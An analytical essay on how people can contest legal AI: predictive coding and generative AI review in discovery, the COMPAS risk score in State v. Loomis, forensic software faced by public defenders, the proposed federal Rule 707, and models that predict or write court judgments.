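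A large case can require reviewing and producing millions of documents. According to *Gamesmanship in Modern Discovery Tech*, by Guha, Henderson and Zambrano, a 2012 study by the research organisation RAND found that this work could cost nearly 18,000 dollars per gigabyte, and that most of the cases it covered involved more than 100 gigabytes. Around 2010, lawyers began using predictive coding, which is machine learning that sorts documents by relevance.

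### How lawyers estimate what they missed

Lawyers start by labelling a small set of documents as relevant or irrelevant. A model learns from these labels and estimates how likely each remaining document is to be relevant. Training usually takes several rounds. In one common method, the lawyers label the documents whose relevance the model predicts with the least certainty, until the model performs well enough. In another, they read and label the documents the model ranks highest, retrain it on those labels, and stop when it no longer finds any that look relevant.

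Nobody reads most of the documents that the model ranks low, so the lawyers have to estimate how many relevant ones it missed. They do this by reading a random sample, called a validation sample.

Suppose the worker's employer has 100,000 emails to search. That isn't many. Endo (2018), in *Technological Opacity & Procedural Injustice*, calculates that three supervisors can exceed it in a year. The other numbers here are invented. The model marks 12,000 emails as relevant, and the lawyers read them all and confirm 9,000. Precision, the share of marked documents that really are relevant, is therefore 75 percent. The lawyers then read 2,400 of the 88,000 emails that the model set aside, and find 60 relevant ones. That is 2.5 percent, which lawyers call the elusion rate, and it suggests that the model missed about 2,200 relevant emails in all. Recall, the share of all relevant documents that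 the search found, is then

9,000 ÷ (9,000 + 2,200) = 80 percent.

Because the sample might be unlucky, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 77 to 85 percent.

The two sides in a lawsuit often agree on a target of 70 percent for both measures, so this search would pass easily even though it missed about 2,200 relevant emails. Recall also counts every relevant document equally, so missing an email in which a supervisor orders a colleague to delete overtime hours would lower it by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

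### A tool that professionals can question

*Shaping Our Tools* (Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan, 2020) argues that professionals need software they can question and shape while they use it. It takes the idea from software that scores psychotherapists and extends it to fields such as medicine and law. Most of its examples are medical, but it names predictive coding as a case where the approach would help.

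They define contestability as "the ability to challenge machine predictions". They want contestability, as a design goal, to cover more than disputes over single outcomes. They prefer built-in contestation to appeals and exception procedures, so that the system learns from the people who challenge it. They hope this approach will serve designers and decision subjects as well as users.

Transparency alone doesn't achieve this, in their view, because a person can have all the code and data and still not understand how a model works. Explanations have limits too. People explain things to one another by picking a few reasons that suit the listener, but a model may use 500 features, and a professional would learn almost nothing from a list of them all. An explanation also passes knowledge only from the machine to the human, and sometimes the human needs to pass knowledge to the machine. Kluttz,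 Kohli and Mulligan add that research hasn't settled whether explanations lead to better decisions.

Suppose the supervisors in the wage case wrote "keep Friday off the sheet" when they wanted unpaid overtime. The model ranks these emails low because no email in the training set used the phrase. Reading the code would not reveal the problem. An explanation might correctly show the lawyer that one of these emails contains no words like "salary", but it would not change the email's rank. With a contestable tool, she could relabel the email, see which others moved up with it, and lower the cut-off if many relevant ones were just below it.

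Several of the chapter's design proposals would help her do this. Users should be able to change inputs and see what happens, as they can with Google's What-If Tool, and explanations should adapt to what the user knows. Experts should be able to refine a model during development and after release. Professionals should set thresholds themselves, in view of everyone who uses the system, instead of accepting a default.

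Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan want regulation that encourages contestable designs. They point to an American law that exempts some clinical software from approval as a medical device if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A court could similarly look more favourably on a discovery tool whose results lawyers can examine and correct. In their chapter, they describe contestable design as a research agenda and don't test it.

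Professional rules already make lawyers responsible for discovery. A lawyer must certify that, to the best of her knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, what she hands over is complete and correct, and a court can punish her if she fails to inquire properly. Kluttz and his co-authors consider such rules necessary but don't want to rely on them so heavily, because legal remedies come after the failure, deal with one case at a time and cost a lot. In discovery, these remedies also depend on somebody noticing that a document is missing, which is unlikely with 2,200 emails that nobody has read.

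### Why lawyers rarely question it

Mulligan and Kluttz (2019), in *AI, Professionals, and Professional Work*, studied how the legal profession uses predictive coding systems. They held in-depth, semi-structured interviews with people at the companies that develop and sell the systems, and with the legal professionals who decide whether and how to use them. They found that the systems and their vendors were changing lawyers' relationships with clients, and that lawyers were struggling to work out what their professional duties now required. They concluded that lawyers should be in "deeper conversation" with the software instead of passively receiving its results.

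*Who needs imagination?* (Lurie and Mulligan, 2021), a later paper from the same project, suggests that few lawyers want that conversation. It is based on 20 interviews with Americans who design, buy or use the tools, and on 15 hours of training videos. Lurie had earlier studied the publishers who complained about Google's fact-checks, and they were much keener to object than the lawyers.

Many interviewees had volunteered or been recommended as leaders in using the technology, but at first said the researchers should talk to someone else at their firm. A senior partner described colleagues' attitude as "it's AI. It's magic." About three quarters of the main training video from Relativity, the market leader, covered how to navigate the interface.

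The lawyers left the technical side to consultants, vendors and in-house specialists. One of these specialists said his firm had almost never seen a statistical measure in a discovery agreement that could survive basic scrutiny, and that people argued about recall and precision in court when nobody present understood statistics. Clients pushed for the tools to save money, and vendors increasingly dealt with clients directly, so law firms had less say in which tools were used.

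The interviewees mainly worried that the software's mistakes might lead them to hand over privileged documents. They usually protected themselves with an agreement that lets a party take such documents back, and they also checked the documents marked for production. They were generally unconcerned about relevant documents that the software had missed.

This is a problem for the design proposal because predictive coding already has some of the features it calls for. Lawyers supply the examples that train the model and can look at every prediction it makes. Lurie and Mulligan suggest that this access may satisfy lawyers' curiosity by giving them an illusion of control. But lawyers also have little reason to look further, and better controls won't change that. A wrong score harms the therapist herself, whereas a missed email usually harms the other side and may help the lawyer's own client.

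Twenty interviews can't show how common these attitudes are or measure how many documents the tools miss. One interviewee did worry, because she thought she could blame a contract lawyer for a mistake but would have to take the blame for the software's mistakes herself. If more senior lawyers thought this way, contestable tools would probably get more use.

### What the other side lacks

The proposal can blur the difference between two kinds of challenge. The employer's lawyer may challenge her own tool because it ranks an email wrongly, and the worker may challenge the result because she thinks the employer has left emails out. A better tool helps the lawyer, but the worker can't use it or see the emails it set aside. A better tool could even leave the worker worse off, since a lawyer who can shape the model can train it to apply a narrow reading of the worker's request.

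Endo is concerned with the worker. Predictive coding generally doesn't explain its results, and certainly not in terms of the legal issues in her case. She can either hire an expert, who may cost more than her claim is worth, or trust a process she doesn't understand. Endo argues that even when the search is accurate, the proceedings lose some legitimacy if she can't understand them and take part. The early court cases hardly raised this problem because both sides could afford experts. One case was between two mining companies, each worth more than 25 billion dollars. Endo therefore wants courts to count lost participation as a harm when they weigh what a fair procedure requires.

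Without the software, however, the worker might get fewer emails or none. Federal rules limit discovery to what is proportionate to the case, and an employer could plausibly argue that a small wage claim does not justify having people read 100,000 emails. Engstrom and Gelbach (2020), in *Legal Tech, Civil Procedure, and the Future of Adversarialism*, expect a similar trade-off across the legal system. They think discovery tools may well reduce both costs and the gap in costs between the parties, while legal technology widens the gap in information between rich and poor litigants.

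Courts could narrow that information gap by making the producing party, here the employer, disclose how it trained and tested its model. Some did so at first. Judge Andrew Peck approved predictive coding in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* in 2012, and other judges later asked for cooperation and openness. Guha and colleagues report that one judge required full disclosure of the technology and method, "including the documents used to 'train' the computer".

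Producing parties objected that such demands caused delay and expense and would discourage them from using the technology. They also wanted to protect their work product, the case preparation a lawyer may generally keep from an opponent. Courts then became more deferential. In *Winfield v. City of New York* (2017), a federal court said that judges should not let parties investigate each other's training of the software without good cause, such as gross negligence or a failure to produce particular documents known or likely to exist.

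That standard is hard to meet from outside. The worker needs evidence of a gap before she can see the validation results, which are the most direct evidence of one. She might still meet the standard if she kept a copy of an email that the employer failed to produce, or if a witness mentions one. A customer suing a company she never worked for has fewer such opportunities.

### Language models as reviewers

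Large language models now do some of this work, and courts are applying the same standard to them. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, subscribers accuse LinkedIn of monopolising professional networking and overcharging them. LinkedIn narrowed its files with 25 sets of search terms and planned to have a tool called Relativity aiR decide which of the remaining 204,444 documents were relevant, with people checking only samples of its decisions. The tool compares each document with written instructions, rather than learning from labelled examples, and returns a recommendation, the passages behind it and a reason, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* (2026).

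The subscribers asked the court to stop LinkedIn from filtering files with search terms before running the tool, to make it run the tool on the complete files of all 19 employees involved, and to order it to disclose validation figures such as the elusion rate. On 30 June 2026, Judge Laurel Beeler refused all three requests. She considered using the complete files disproportionate because they would have totaled several terabytes. She told the two sides to discuss the search terms, since the subscribers had objected to filtering in general without showing that any particular terms were too narrow.

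According to Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026), she had two independent reasons for refusing the validation figures: LinkedIn had already disclosed what the order governing electronic documents required, and the subscribers had not identified a specific deficiency. The New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026) credits LinkedIn's sampling and validation with making its use of the tool defensible. But the subscribers have to take the results on trust. Even a good recall figure for the 204,444 documents would not count relevant ones that the search terms had already removed. Guha and colleagues list this weakness among the ways a party can make its search look better than it was.

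The subscribers never challenged the use of generative AI for final decisions on relevance, and Beeler did not have to rule on it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026), where Peck now works, calls this the first federal decision to accept such use, which is therefore true only in a limited sense. The Competition Appeal Tribunal in London was more cautious in *Gormsen v. Meta* in December 2025. It neither required nor prohibited AI review, and found it generally acceptable as a supplement to human review, with rigorous checks.

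A week after Beeler's order, a judge in the same federal district approved a very different arrangement in *James v. Cerebras Systems*. The parties had agreed to disclose the model and its version, any filtering before the AI review, and every prompt (the instructions they give the model). A side that changes a prompt must show the other side the changes within three business days, according to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026).

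Prompts could make the second contest much easier. A worker without an expert can do little with thousands of labelled emails, but she can read an instruction to look for "records of salary payments" and object that it leaves out messages about unpaid overtime. The tool's reasons for each document would help her too, if she could see them. Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer* lists prompts and the AI's written output among the questions that *Schulte* leaves open. According to Favro's *Court Issues Production Order for AI Search Prompts*, a federal court in Connecticut has ordered a party to produce its search prompts, but only in the narrower setting of discovery from an expert. eDiscovery Today was surprised that the parties in *Cerebras* disclosed their prompts voluntarily, since they might have claimed them as work product.

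They could negotiate this because both were sophisticated, as Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) notes. The worker has much less to bargain with. She probably holds few documents, so she can't offer her employer openness in return, and she may not know which terms to ask for.

The *Cerebras* agreement also sets a standard of accuracy. The parties must check a sample of the documents the AI rejects, sized for 95 percent confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points, and they expect an elusion rate of at most 3 percent. This figure is a target and does not show how well language models perform. A low elusion rate also does not guarantee high recall. If 3 percent of the 88,000 rejected emails in the wage case were relevant, the search would have missed 2,640. With 9,000 relevant emails found, recall would be 77 percent. If the model had found only 1,000,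 recall would be 27 percent at the same elusion rate. The worker should therefore ask for the recall figure as well.

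## Risk scores and forensic software in criminal courts

People accused of crimes have stronger rights than the worker who has to trust her employer's search. In the United States, they are entitled to a lawyer even if they can't afford one, they can challenge the evidence against them, and a judge must sentence them based on accurate information. It is much less clear how well these rights work against software, such as programs that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or link his DNA to a gun.

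### The score in Eric Loomis's file

Prosecutors in Wisconsin believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge ordered a report on his background, which included a risk assessment from COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to score three risks from 1 to 10: reoffending before trial, reoffending in general, and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three.

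The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor still cited them as factors in the sentence. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, including his history under supervision, and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

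Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that he couldn't check whether his scores were accurate, because Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret and did not disclose how COMPAS weighed the facts about him. He had good precedents. In 1977 the US Supreme Court set aside a death sentence because the judge relied partly on a report that the defence had not seen, and a Wisconsin court later held that judges can't simply refuse to show defendants their background reports.

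In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Bradley (2016) rejected the comparison for the Wisconsin Supreme Court. Loomis had seen the same report as the judge. It listed 21 questions and answers about matters such as his 12 earlier arrests, and he could check every answer. He could also argue that other information showed the scores were wrong.

As with the refused loan, checking the data can reveal a wrong entry but not a faulty model. If COMPAS gave too much weight to arrests, Loomis had no way to find out. He could mention a steady job to the judge, for example, but nobody in the courtroom could tell how much the score already reflected such facts.

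The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used Loomis's sex. He believed that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state believed that it compared men only with other men. The court did not settle this, but held that using sex made the scores more accurate. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and got few answers. The court had also refused to accept a brief from Northpointe, though she wrote that it "needed all the help it could get."

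She also cited a study in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests performed as well as COMPAS. If that is generally true, the secrecy was unnecessary as well as unfair, because a judge could get an equally good prediction from a formula that any defendant can check.

### What the court allowed

The court let judges go on using COMPAS, but with limits. They may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be. The scores may help them decide whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, but may not be the determining factor. A judge must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Finally, every report that includes COMPAS scores must warn the judge that

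- the company has kept secret how COMPAS calculates them
- they identify groups at high risk, not particular individuals
- some studies suggest that COMPAS may rate minority offenders as high-risk disproportionately often
- nobody has yet checked its accuracy for Wisconsin's population
- its makers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

These warnings are sensible, but they inform the judge and give the defendant no new basis for a challenge. *Algorithmic Injustice* (Freeman, 2016) argues that the court failed to protect defendants' right to due process. equivant's own summary, *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, emphasises that Wisconsin can continue to use the company's product.

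### Does the judge still decide?

*The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) describes proposals to replace judges altogether. COMPAS instead leaves a judge in charge, and much of the court's reasoning depends on this. Judges can disregard a score that doesn't fit the defendant, and must explain their sentences. Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with tools like COMPAS in about 10 percent of cases. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it.

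Outsiders cannot easily tell which of these a judge has done. When Loomis challenged his sentence, the sentencing judge said he would have imposed exactly the same one without COMPAS. The Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that the judge had given the score little or no weight. The judge may well have been right, since Loomis had a long record. But he had named the risk assessment among his reasons at the time, and nobody can repeat the hearing without it. If courts accept such assurances after the fact, a defendant can hardly ever show that a score changed his sentence.

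The court's distinction between permitted and forbidden uses of the score is also slight. A judge may consider the score when deciding whether an offender can live safely in the community, but not when deciding whether to imprison him, and for Loomis these were practically the same question.

Angèle Christin found that judges avoided risk scores, partly because they knew nothing about the companies that built the tools (cited in Jin and Salehi 2024, *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*). If this is typical, the scores do less harm than critics fear, although defendants still can't know whether their own judges use them. Jin and Salehi's own interviews suggest that judges are much less sceptical of software that produces evidence for the prosecution.

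### What public defenders encountered

Jin and Salehi interviewed 17 people between December 2022 and August 2023. Thirteen were public defenders, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer, and four helped defenders with science or technology. They had dealt with facial recognition, software that locates gunshots from their sound, and probabilistic genotyping, which interprets DNA samples too complex for an analyst to assess by hand.

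Genotyping software compares two hypotheses, for example that a sample contains DNA from the defendant and two strangers, or from three strangers. It calculates how probable the sample would be under each and divides the first probability by the second to get a likelihood ratio. In an invented example, the probabilities are one in a million and one in a million billion, so the ratio is a billion, which strongly favors the first hypothesis. But the defendant's brother shares much of his DNA. If the second hypothesis includes the brother instead of one of the strangers, the sample's probability under it might be one in 100 million, and the ratio would fall to 100.

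The choice of hypotheses therefore matters a great deal, and one defender complained that labs tested only the prosecution's hypotheses. Defenders can ask for another run, but some labs tell the prosecutor about such requests, which reveals the defence's strategy. Jurors may not realise that the ratio depends on a choice of hypotheses. One participant said that a ratio of 800 octillion sounds like certainty to jurors.

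Defenders may not learn that the police used facial recognition. The software returns a list of possible matches, an officer picks one, and a detective shows a witness that person's photo along with photos of five other people. If the witness recognises him, the police arrest him, and the file may mention only the witness. Some defenders also had DNA reports based on genotyping software but didn't realise it, because they didn't know the terms that indicate its use.

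Even defenders who know about the software may find that nobody kept the records they need. One participant asked a company for its bug reports and learned that there were none. Another said that police had to save only the first eight results of a facial recognition search that returned about 200. A third had seen no tests of a popular gunshot detector in big cities, where tall buildings and traffic might make it less accurate.

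Companies withheld other information as a trade secret. One company's confidentiality agreement, read strictly, would have required an expert who found a fault to get the company's permission before telling the court. Defenders also struggled to find experts, because many work for the government or for the companies, and the few independent ones are overworked. In one defender's jurisdiction, experts were not paid until the end of the case. Defenders also have little time. In one national survey, almost three quarters of county offices exceeded the recommended maximum of 150 serious or 400 minor cases per lawyer per year.

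Judges were often reluctant to question the software. Participants thought some judges confused genotyping with ordinary DNA analysis, which is very reliable for a good sample from one person. Others deferred to the police, and one defender suspected that appointed judges feared for their reappointment. These are defenders' opinions of judges who rule against them, and Jin and Salehi did not interview judges, prosecutors, lab analysts or developers.

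When a challenge looked likely to succeed, prosecutors or companies sometimes withdrew the evidence, or prosecutors offered a better plea deal. Defenders have to put their current client first, so they usually accepted the deal. They then had learned nothing more about the software's faults when it was used against their next client.

### What better design could change

Design research offers explanations, records, human review and tools for outside scrutiny. They would help with some of these obstacles much more than others.

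| Obstacle | What design could contribute | What else defenders would need |
|---|---|---|
| The defence doesn't know about the software | A log of every search, linked to the case file | A legal duty to disclose it |
| Nobody kept the records | Automatic storage of all results, settings and known bugs | A rule against deleting them |
| The lab tests only one pair of hypotheses | Software that runs several alternatives by default | The lab's cooperation |
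| The company claims trade secrecy | A version that outside experts can test | A court order or a condition in the purchase contract |
| The police call the result only a lead | A record of how the search led to the arrest | A right to challenge leads as well as evidence |
| Judges and jurors trust the result too readily | Clear explanations of error rates and of what a ratio means | An expert, and a judge willing to listen |
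| Experts are scarce | Testing tools that lawyers and technologists can use together | Money |
| Prosecutors withdraw the evidence | Public test results that outlast the case | Independent testing before anyone uses the software |

Better records would probably achieve the most for the least effort, since a program can easily save 200 results instead of eight. Human review, which homeowners and social media users wanted so much, would add little here because an officer already compares the faces, an analyst already runs the DNA software, and a judge already hears the case. The defenders complain that these people don't question the software enough.

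A court order can overcome secrecy. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court held that defendants who show a particular need can access the source code of DNA software under an order that protects the company's secrets. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), the same court required prosecutors to disclose details of a facial recognition search that had helped police find a suspect. But a court can't order a company to disclose records that don't exist, such as bug reports it never wrote, and source code is of little use to a defender who can't pay someone to analyze it.

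Jin and Salehi recommend rigorous, independent testing before the government uses forensic software in criminal cases, which would spare defenders from having to discover faults one client at a time. They also want defenders to help design the tests, so that the conditions resemble those in real cases. Participants suggested taking account of local geography and population, and reporting how often a method wrongly classifies evidence as inconclusive. Laws on forensic software should also consider results that lead to an arrest but never appear at trial.

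This last recommendation may matter most for facial recognition. A defender can ask for a hearing on whether evidence is reliable enough for the jury, but only if the prosecution plans to present it. If the prosecution presents the witness but not the facial recognition search, there is no search evidence to exclude. One participant had asked judges to extend these hearings to evidence used only as a lead, and most refused.

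### A rule for machine evidence

In American federal courts, Rule 702 requires whoever calls an expert to show that the testimony rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. It is not clear that the rule covers software whose output reaches the jury without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a witness who merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin says that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant did it.

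In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The rule would have required machine-generated evidence presented without an expert to meet Rule 702's standards, with an exception for "basic scientific instruments", according to UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association considered the problem urgent, especially in criminal cases, while a few commenters saw no problem yet. Some critics worried that the rule would encourage parties to present AI evidence without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face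 Decisive Votes*.

The committee's revised draft, from May 2026, is stricter. It covers artificial intelligence instead of all machine-generated evidence. It ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, and it requires reasonable notice to the other side. A draft note suggests that judges ask whether

- the training data represent the population involved in the case
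- anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- the system keeps records that let others reproduce or audit the result
- independent evaluators have tested the system, and they and the opponent have access to it
- the opponent has received as much information as a human expert would have to disclose.

Judges should usually exclude a system's result if nobody can explain how the system reached it, unless an expert can show, for instance from validation studies, that the system rarely makes mistakes.

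The rule would address many of the defenders' complaints about DNA software, but it would do little about facial recognition that police use only to find a suspect, because it concerns evidence at trial. It would not have helped Loomis either. He argued that COMPAS would fail the test for expert evidence, and Bradley replied that the rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing. The federal rules also don't bind state courts, which try most American criminal cases, and the states have not agreed on a solution of their own.

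The proposed rule may never take effect. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee decided in May not to seek public comments on the new draft, and that its parent committee sent the proposal back for further study in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years away. The committee then scheduled a symposium for October on whether the rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. By November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

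## Models that predict or write court judgments

Eric Loomis's judge considered his risk score along with other factors, and still had to explain the sentence himself. Researchers have also built models that predict the outcome of a whole case, and language models can now write the judgment. If a court adopted such a model's output as its decision, the losing side would have to contest a ruling that has the force of law and may bind people in later cases.

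### From the facts of a case to its outcome

Judgment prediction means predicting a court's decision from information about the case. McBride, in *The impact of data-driven legal technologies*, traces attempts to do this with machine learning back to 1974. Some models don't use legal text. One from 2017 predicted US Supreme Court decisions with 70 percent accuracy from details such as the date, the judges' names and the lower court's decision.

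Most current models take a description of the facts as input. In a widely used dataset from the European Court of Human Rights, the input is the part of a judgment that sets out what happened, and the output is a 1 for each article of the European Convention on Human Rights that the court found was violated and a 0 for every other article. Valvoda and colleagues give the example of Ivana Dvořáčková, who was born in 1981 with Down's syndrome and a damaged heart and lungs and lived in a health institution in Bratislava. The correct output for her case is a 1 for Article 2 (the right to life) and Article 6 (the right to a fair trial), and a 0 for the rest.

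A model trained with judges' decisions as labels learns to imitate judges. *The Judge Variable* (2025) trains separate models on the decisions of individual judges and compares them with a model trained on many judges' cases.

However, the models have an easier task than a judge. A judge writes the statement of facts after deciding the case, and her choice of facts is part of her argument, so the statement contains hints about the outcome. She has also heard evidence and arguments from both sides, which the dataset leaves out. The zeros are also ambiguous, because a 0 for Article 8 may mean either that the applicant claimed a violation and lost or that nobody mentioned Article 8. McBride notes that reported scores for some systems exceed 90 percent, but that properly designed experiments usually produce more modest ones.

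Datasets for finding relevant precedents have a similar flaw. They treat the cases that a judge cited as the right answers, and probably omit many that the losing side relied on, which are the ones someone needs for an appeal. Valvoda and colleagues would therefore rather train models on claims and briefs, the written arguments that lawyers submit to the court.

### Reasons that the public can challenge

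Their paper, released as a preprint in 2023 and published in a journal in 2024, is mainly about common law systems such as those of England and the United States. In these systems, a judge's decision can become a rule for later cases with similar facts, so judges make law as well as apply it.

Valvoda and colleagues argue that the rule of law requires people to be able to understand the law that governs them, including why a court decided as it did. Otherwise they can't criticise or challenge the decision. A court therefore owes reasons to the public as well as to the parties. A model that only returns a 1 for Article 6 gives them no reasoning to dispute.

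They name two other technical problems. Judges often have to decide whether a witness is honest or what a defendant intended, which is hard to do from text alone. Courts also sometimes have to develop the law on questions that divide society, such as abortion, but a model trained on old judgments will tend to repeat past approaches.

Better models might solve all this, but three of their worries would apply even to a model as good as a human judge.

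The first is the concentration of power. England had 3,174 judicial posts when they wrote, and judges who work separately can check one another. A single model would give much of the judges' power to whoever builds or chooses it. Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, calls the choice of a language model "an exercise of legal judgment", because models give different answers to questions such as whether a contract is a promise or merely an option to perform or pay.

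Valvoda and colleagues also expect a more brittle legal system. A power cut or cyberattack could stop many courts at once, and a bad precedent could spread before anyone had time to test it.

Finally, they worry that it is unclear whether the researchers, the engineers or the company should be accountable for a machine's ruling. Unlike a model, a human judge also has to live under the law she makes.

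For these reasons, they would automate the work of lawyers before that of judges. A lawyer's argument is good if it persuades the court, which is much easier to measure than whether a judgment is just. Clients can sue a negligent firm or switch to another, and a fault in one firm's software needn't affect the others. They admit that one or two suppliers might come to dominate the market. Clients may also never notice that the software missed their best argument, so competition protects them less than it might seem to.

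The paper discusses contestability as a research topic in a single sentence, which cites Mitra, Hirsch and Vaccaro. Hirsch's proposals would suit a judge who uses a model for a first draft, because she could trace a conclusion to passages in the evidence and overrule it. Mitra's questions would help a litigant find out whether she would have won with a written contract. Vaccaro's work on appeals shows how a faulty rule can survive many successful challenges. But none of the three deals with decisions whose reasons become law for other people. Unlike a moderator who restores an account, a judge who departs from a precedent has to persuade higher courts and the public that she was right.

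### When the law has to change

In 1896 the US Supreme Court accepted racial segregation as long as the separate facilities were equal, and in 1954 it rejected this doctrine for public schools. A model trained on the judgments in between would mostly have predicted that segregation was lawful, and it would have been right until shortly before 1954. The law changed because families and their lawyers kept bringing cases despite unfavorable precedents. Fewer might have tried if they had seen a reliable model's estimate of their chances.

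Delacroix (2022) argues in *Diachronic interpretability and machine learning systems* that people must be able to contest a system in five years' time as well as today. Social change can make what a system has learned useless. People can also lose the ability to question it, because the practice of arguing about conflicting values declines if nobody keeps demanding better ways of doing things. She calls for features that support "ensemble contestability", which her slides describe as collective contestation over time. COHUBICOL's *Keep the change* builds on her work and adds that law can adapt because its words allow more than one interpretation.

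Retraining the model regularly would solve only part of this problem. A model can learn new law only from judgments that depart from the old law, and somebody has to write those first. If the model wrote most judgments, it would learn largely from its own output.

Updates also create a problem because users may not understand why the same input now produces a different output (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026, *Update Opacity*). A human court that abandons a precedent normally explains why, but an updated model might decide identical cases differently in March and April even though nobody had argued for a change.

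### A model at first instance, a human on appeal

Some advocates of automation would leave almost no room for challenges. In one proposal, officials set a target, such as 40 percent fewer traffic accidents, and models write and apply the rules to reach it. Anyone who disagreed would have to lobby the officials.

A more moderate proposal is to let software replace judges in the lowest courts, such as England's county courts, and have human judges hear the appeals. Experienced judges would continue to develop precedent. If reviewing a judgment takes less work than writing one, an expert could even check every decision.

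The case for using models to predict or write judgments is strong. People who can't afford a lawsuit don't benefit from human judges, however good those judges are. Software could make cases faster, their costs more predictable and courts easier to reach from remote places. Valvoda and colleagues themselves say that refusing to use language technology in law could be a moral failure comparable to withholding a new medical treatment.

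Private arbitration, in which the parties agree to accept someone else's ruling, may adopt the technology before courts do. In *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) say their AI arbitrator performs as well as human ones and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to $10,000. Because they are selling it, someone else needs to check the claim about quality.

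Consistency is another advantage. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) cites a study in which Israeli parole boards ruled favourably in about 65 percent of cases just after a food break and in almost none just before the next one. Other researchers have disputed that hunger was the cause. A model doesn't get tired, but if it makes a mistake, it may repeat it in every similar case.

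Suppose a court decides 10,000 disputes a year over tenants' deposits. Human judges get 6 percent wrong, and their mistakes are scattered at random. A model makes only one kind of mistake, rejecting all 400 valid claims from tenants with oral agreements because the judgments it learned from nearly always mention written ones. Of the people who wrongly lose, 5 percent appeal, and all their appeals succeed.

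| | Human judges | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 600 | 400 |
| Corrected on appeal | 30 | 20 |
| Still wrong | 570 | 380 |
| Valid oral-agreement claims still lost, out of 400 | about 23 | 380 |

Fewer people get a wrong result with the model, which is a serious argument for using it. But a tenant with a valid oral agreement is almost certain to lose, whereas a human judge would probably have decided her case correctly.

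In principle, an appeal can do much more about the model's mistake, which has a single cause, than about the judges' 600 scattered mistakes, which no single ruling could prevent. On average, one in 20 of the wronged tenants appeals, so the first appeal should arrive within about three weeks. If the court takes six months to decide it and then corrects the model, about 220 tenants will have wrongly lost by then, but no more will. Most of those tenants will not have appealed, so the court would also have to reopen their cases to help them. If nobody corrects the model, it will reject another 400 valid claims next year.

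Several things could prevent this. If ten appeal judges share the 20 appeals, each sees two a year and may take them for ordinary mistakes. An appeal rate of five percent may also be far too high an estimate for people with small claims and no lawyer, and at half a percent there would be two appeals a year.

Appeal courts also typically reconsider only the legal arguments and accept the first court's findings of fact. If the model's judgment rejected a tenant's claim that she had an oral agreement, an ordinary appeal wouldn't help her. She would need a new hearing with witnesses, which would use up some of the savings.

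Text that is easy to generate may also overload the human judges. *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a panel of Florida appeal judges criticised a family lawyer for using AI to generate "frivolous, scattershot arguments". Courts could respond by automating appeals too, and *AppellateGen* (2026) is already a benchmark for models that write appeal judgments. But a second model trained on the same judgments might make the same mistake about oral agreements.

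### Lawyers as rule-makers and intermediaries

A tenants' lawyer with several such clients might notice a pattern that each tenant misses. *Recognizing Lawyers as AI Creators and Intermediaries in Contestability* (Mansi and Riedl, 2024) calls lawyers in this position intermediaries because they connect a harmed person with the institutions responsible and turn the harm into a legal argument.

They also call lawyers "AI Creators", because regulation shapes systems before and after release. In their medical examples, American regulators approve some AI devices in advance, and malpractice law determines who is at fault if a patient is harmed. For the deposit court, one rule could require testing the model on unusual tenancies before it decides any cases, and another could require the court to reopen similar cases after a successful appeal. The label somewhat overstates lawyers' role, since legislators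 also make these rules, but lawyers are well placed to see which rules are missing.

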